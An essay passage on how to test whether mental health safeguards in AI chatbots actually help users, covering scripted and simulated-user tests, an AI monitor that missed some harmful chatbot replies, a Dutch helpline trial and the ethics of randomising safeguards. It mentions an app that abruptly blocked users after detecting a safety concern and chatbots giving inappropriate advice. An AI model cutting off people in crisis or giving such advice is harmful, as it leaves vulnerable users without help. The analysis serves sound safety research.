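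Scripted tests are good at catching known failures. An October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the share of replies that followed OpenAI's guidelines from 77% to 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. But if guidelines recommend something harmful, an assistant that follows them more closely will score higher and do more harm.

The same problem affects tests with simulated users, such as SIM-VAIL. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a safety layer developed by Sword Health, where most of them work. When the layer detects a risk, it gives the chatbot a crisis protocol to follow. Psychologists reviewed 662 simulated conversations without knowing that there were two versions. With the layer, the estimated chance of an appropriate response rose to about 88% for both models tested, from 63% for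 GPT-5-chat and 28% for an open model. An appropriate response had to include suitable crisis resources, so a chatbot with a crisis protocol was almost certain to do better.

The psychologists also agreed only moderately on which response was appropriate, scoring 0.43, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In OpenAI's reviews, clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Conversations are more realistic when psychologists play the users. Mpathic does this, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), although the leading AI companies pay it as a consultant.

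A developer could have another AI model check every conversation for harm. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested such a monitor on 100 conversations that clinicians had written. The monitor recognised every user who expressed thoughts of self-harm, but it missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to such thoughts and about a third of those in which the chatbot was rude or otherwise inappropriate. The sample was small, but the result suggests that such a monitor may detect users' distress more reliably than an assistant's mistakes.

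The Dutch suicide prevention helpline compared two crisis referrals in a randomised trial on its website, without a chatbot. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which recruited 1,222 visitors with severe suicidal thoughts who did not expect to contact the helpline. Everyone first chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read general advice, and half read a message that addressed their reason and quoted counsellors and a person who had sought help.

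Among those who finished, 33% of the people with the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 36% of the others, a difference well within chance. People who read the tailored message rated themselves as more likely to get in touch later, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they did. More than a third of participants closed the page before the end, 241 in the tailored group and 209 in the other. Some may have left because the page upset them or because they went to ring a friend. Both groups answered the question about what was stopping them, so the trial did not test whether asking it helps.

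### When fewer flagged messages are bad news

Suppose that a developer runs the large trial and finds that 1,200 of every million users with the new safeguard show signs of suicidal planning, compared with 1,500 without it. The numbers would be the same if the safeguard had helped 300 people, if those 300 had stopped mentioning suicide after learning that it brings a banner or an alert to a parent, or if they had moved to another chatbot.

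Even with random assignment, a developer can show that the safeguard caused a fall in flagged messages, but not that anyone felt better. A rise is just as ambiguous, because users may confide more in an assistant that responds well.

To tell these explanations apart, the developer has to count everyone it assigned to each group, including people who left, and measure distress without relying on flagged messages. It could email both groups a confidential survey that asks about suicidal thoughts and whether they have held anything back from the assistant. If the groups are equally distressed but one has fewer flagged messages, its members are probably hiding their distress. But people who left in anger may not answer. Medical and death records avoid this problem, but they miss people who never seek care.

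### What do chatbot studies report?

Researchers who build mental health chatbots have more reason than most to look for harm, but few have done so systematically. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of such chatbots from 11 countries in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Most of the studies described technical safeguards. Developers in twelve studies had trained the model further on selected material, such as counselling transcripts, and nine studies described written instructions to keep the model within limits.

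Only two of the 21 studies had a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. Five excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which protected them during the research but meant those studies could not show how the safeguards worked for them.

The two studies that monitored adverse events mostly recorded what the chatbot wrote. In a trial of Woebot, researchers noted four undesirable replies, including one that endorsed being hungover, and no serious harm. In a trial of Therabot, clinicians supervised every reply and had to correct the chatbot 13 times, for example when it gave inappropriate medical advice. Such records are less likely to show harm from a safeguard. An app called Clare R blocked users from continuing when it detected a safety concern, the kind of abrupt ending that Ni and Yang fear. The review has no information on what happened to those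 users.

Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots with several layers of protection appeared to do better than those with simple protections. This is plausible, but their findings give it little support, because a chatbot with no reported failures may be one that nobody monitored. Their search also ended in July 2025, and companies may use safeguards they have not described in journals.

### What have companies published?

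OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it tests safeguards. Its reports from October 2025 and May 2026 cover the quality of replies, how often signs of danger occur and which answers people prefer in everyday chats, but not what happened to users afterwards.

OpenAI has followed users outside the chat to study their emotional attachment to ChatGPT. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the company had never studied this before it worked with outside researchers on a survey of more than 4,000 users and on the four-week experiment that linked heavy use to loneliness. The project did not establish whether crisis safeguards work, but it shows that a company can ask users about their well-being and publish unwelcome results.

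Outside researchers can send test messages to an assistant, but without the company's cooperation they cannot decide which users get which safeguard or see who stops using the assistant. The company could give them the results for each group of users without sharing any conversations. It could also publish its plan beforehand so that it cannot choose the most flattering outcome later.

### Is it right to randomise safeguards?

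The obvious objection is that someone might die after getting the worse version. Users came for help and did not volunteer for an experiment, and a person in crisis may be unable to give meaningful consent. Foulkes and colleagues argue that researchers should run a new school trial only if earlier studies give reason to expect a benefit. By that standard, a company should not withhold helpline numbers from suicidal users to test the effect.

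But a company that changes a safeguard for all its users is also experimenting on them, and it learns much less than it would by assigning the change at random. When nobody knows which of two safeguards is better, random assignment does not knowingly give anyone the worse one. In the American skills trial, the people who got nothing extra did better than those who got the training. If the health systems had offered the training to everyone, it might have led to dozens more cases of self-harm without anyone finding out.

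Randomising is easiest to justify when both versions are reasonable and both lead to human help, as in the Dutch trial, where everyone could click through to the helpline. A developer could compare asking about safety once with asking repeatedly, or a short referral with one that includes a question about what is stopping the user from calling. An independent committee should be able to see the results as they come in and stop the trial, as is common in medicine.

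Asking for consent makes the results less representative. About 3,800 people complete the Dutch helpline's self-test each month, but only 2,124 completed the trial's screening questions in two months, so most visitors probably did not take part. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes how the American researchers avoided this. They assigned patients before contacting anyone, never contacted the usual-care group about the trial, and took the outcomes from medical, insurance and death records. This let them include almost 99% of the patients in their analysis, but many of those patients had not agreed to be in a trial.

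A notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough when a developer compares two similar messages, but linking someone's chats to their medical records needs explicit consent, preferably given when the person is well. Even an opt-out would change who takes part. Foulkes and colleagues acknowledge this about schools, but they think opting out should be possible because it gives the most vulnerable pupils a way to avoid harm.

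Follow-up also conflicts with privacy. The Dutch researchers collected no names or internet addresses, which may have made people more willing to answer honestly, but it also meant the researchers couldn't learn who later called. An outside body could match volunteers' accounts to health records and give the company only the totals for each group. People would still have to trust that body with very sensitive information, and some of those at greatest risk would refuse.

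The developer would then have to decide how much evidence of harm justifies withdrawing a safeguard. *Avoiding erroneous decisions* argues that the case against universal school programmes rests on weak evidence, and that acting on it could deprive pupils of help when they most need it. A developer that withdraws a crisis referral after one ambiguous result could do the same to its users. The developer could set its threshold before the trial begins, and require much stronger evidence to withdraw a crisis referral than to drop a reminder to take a break.
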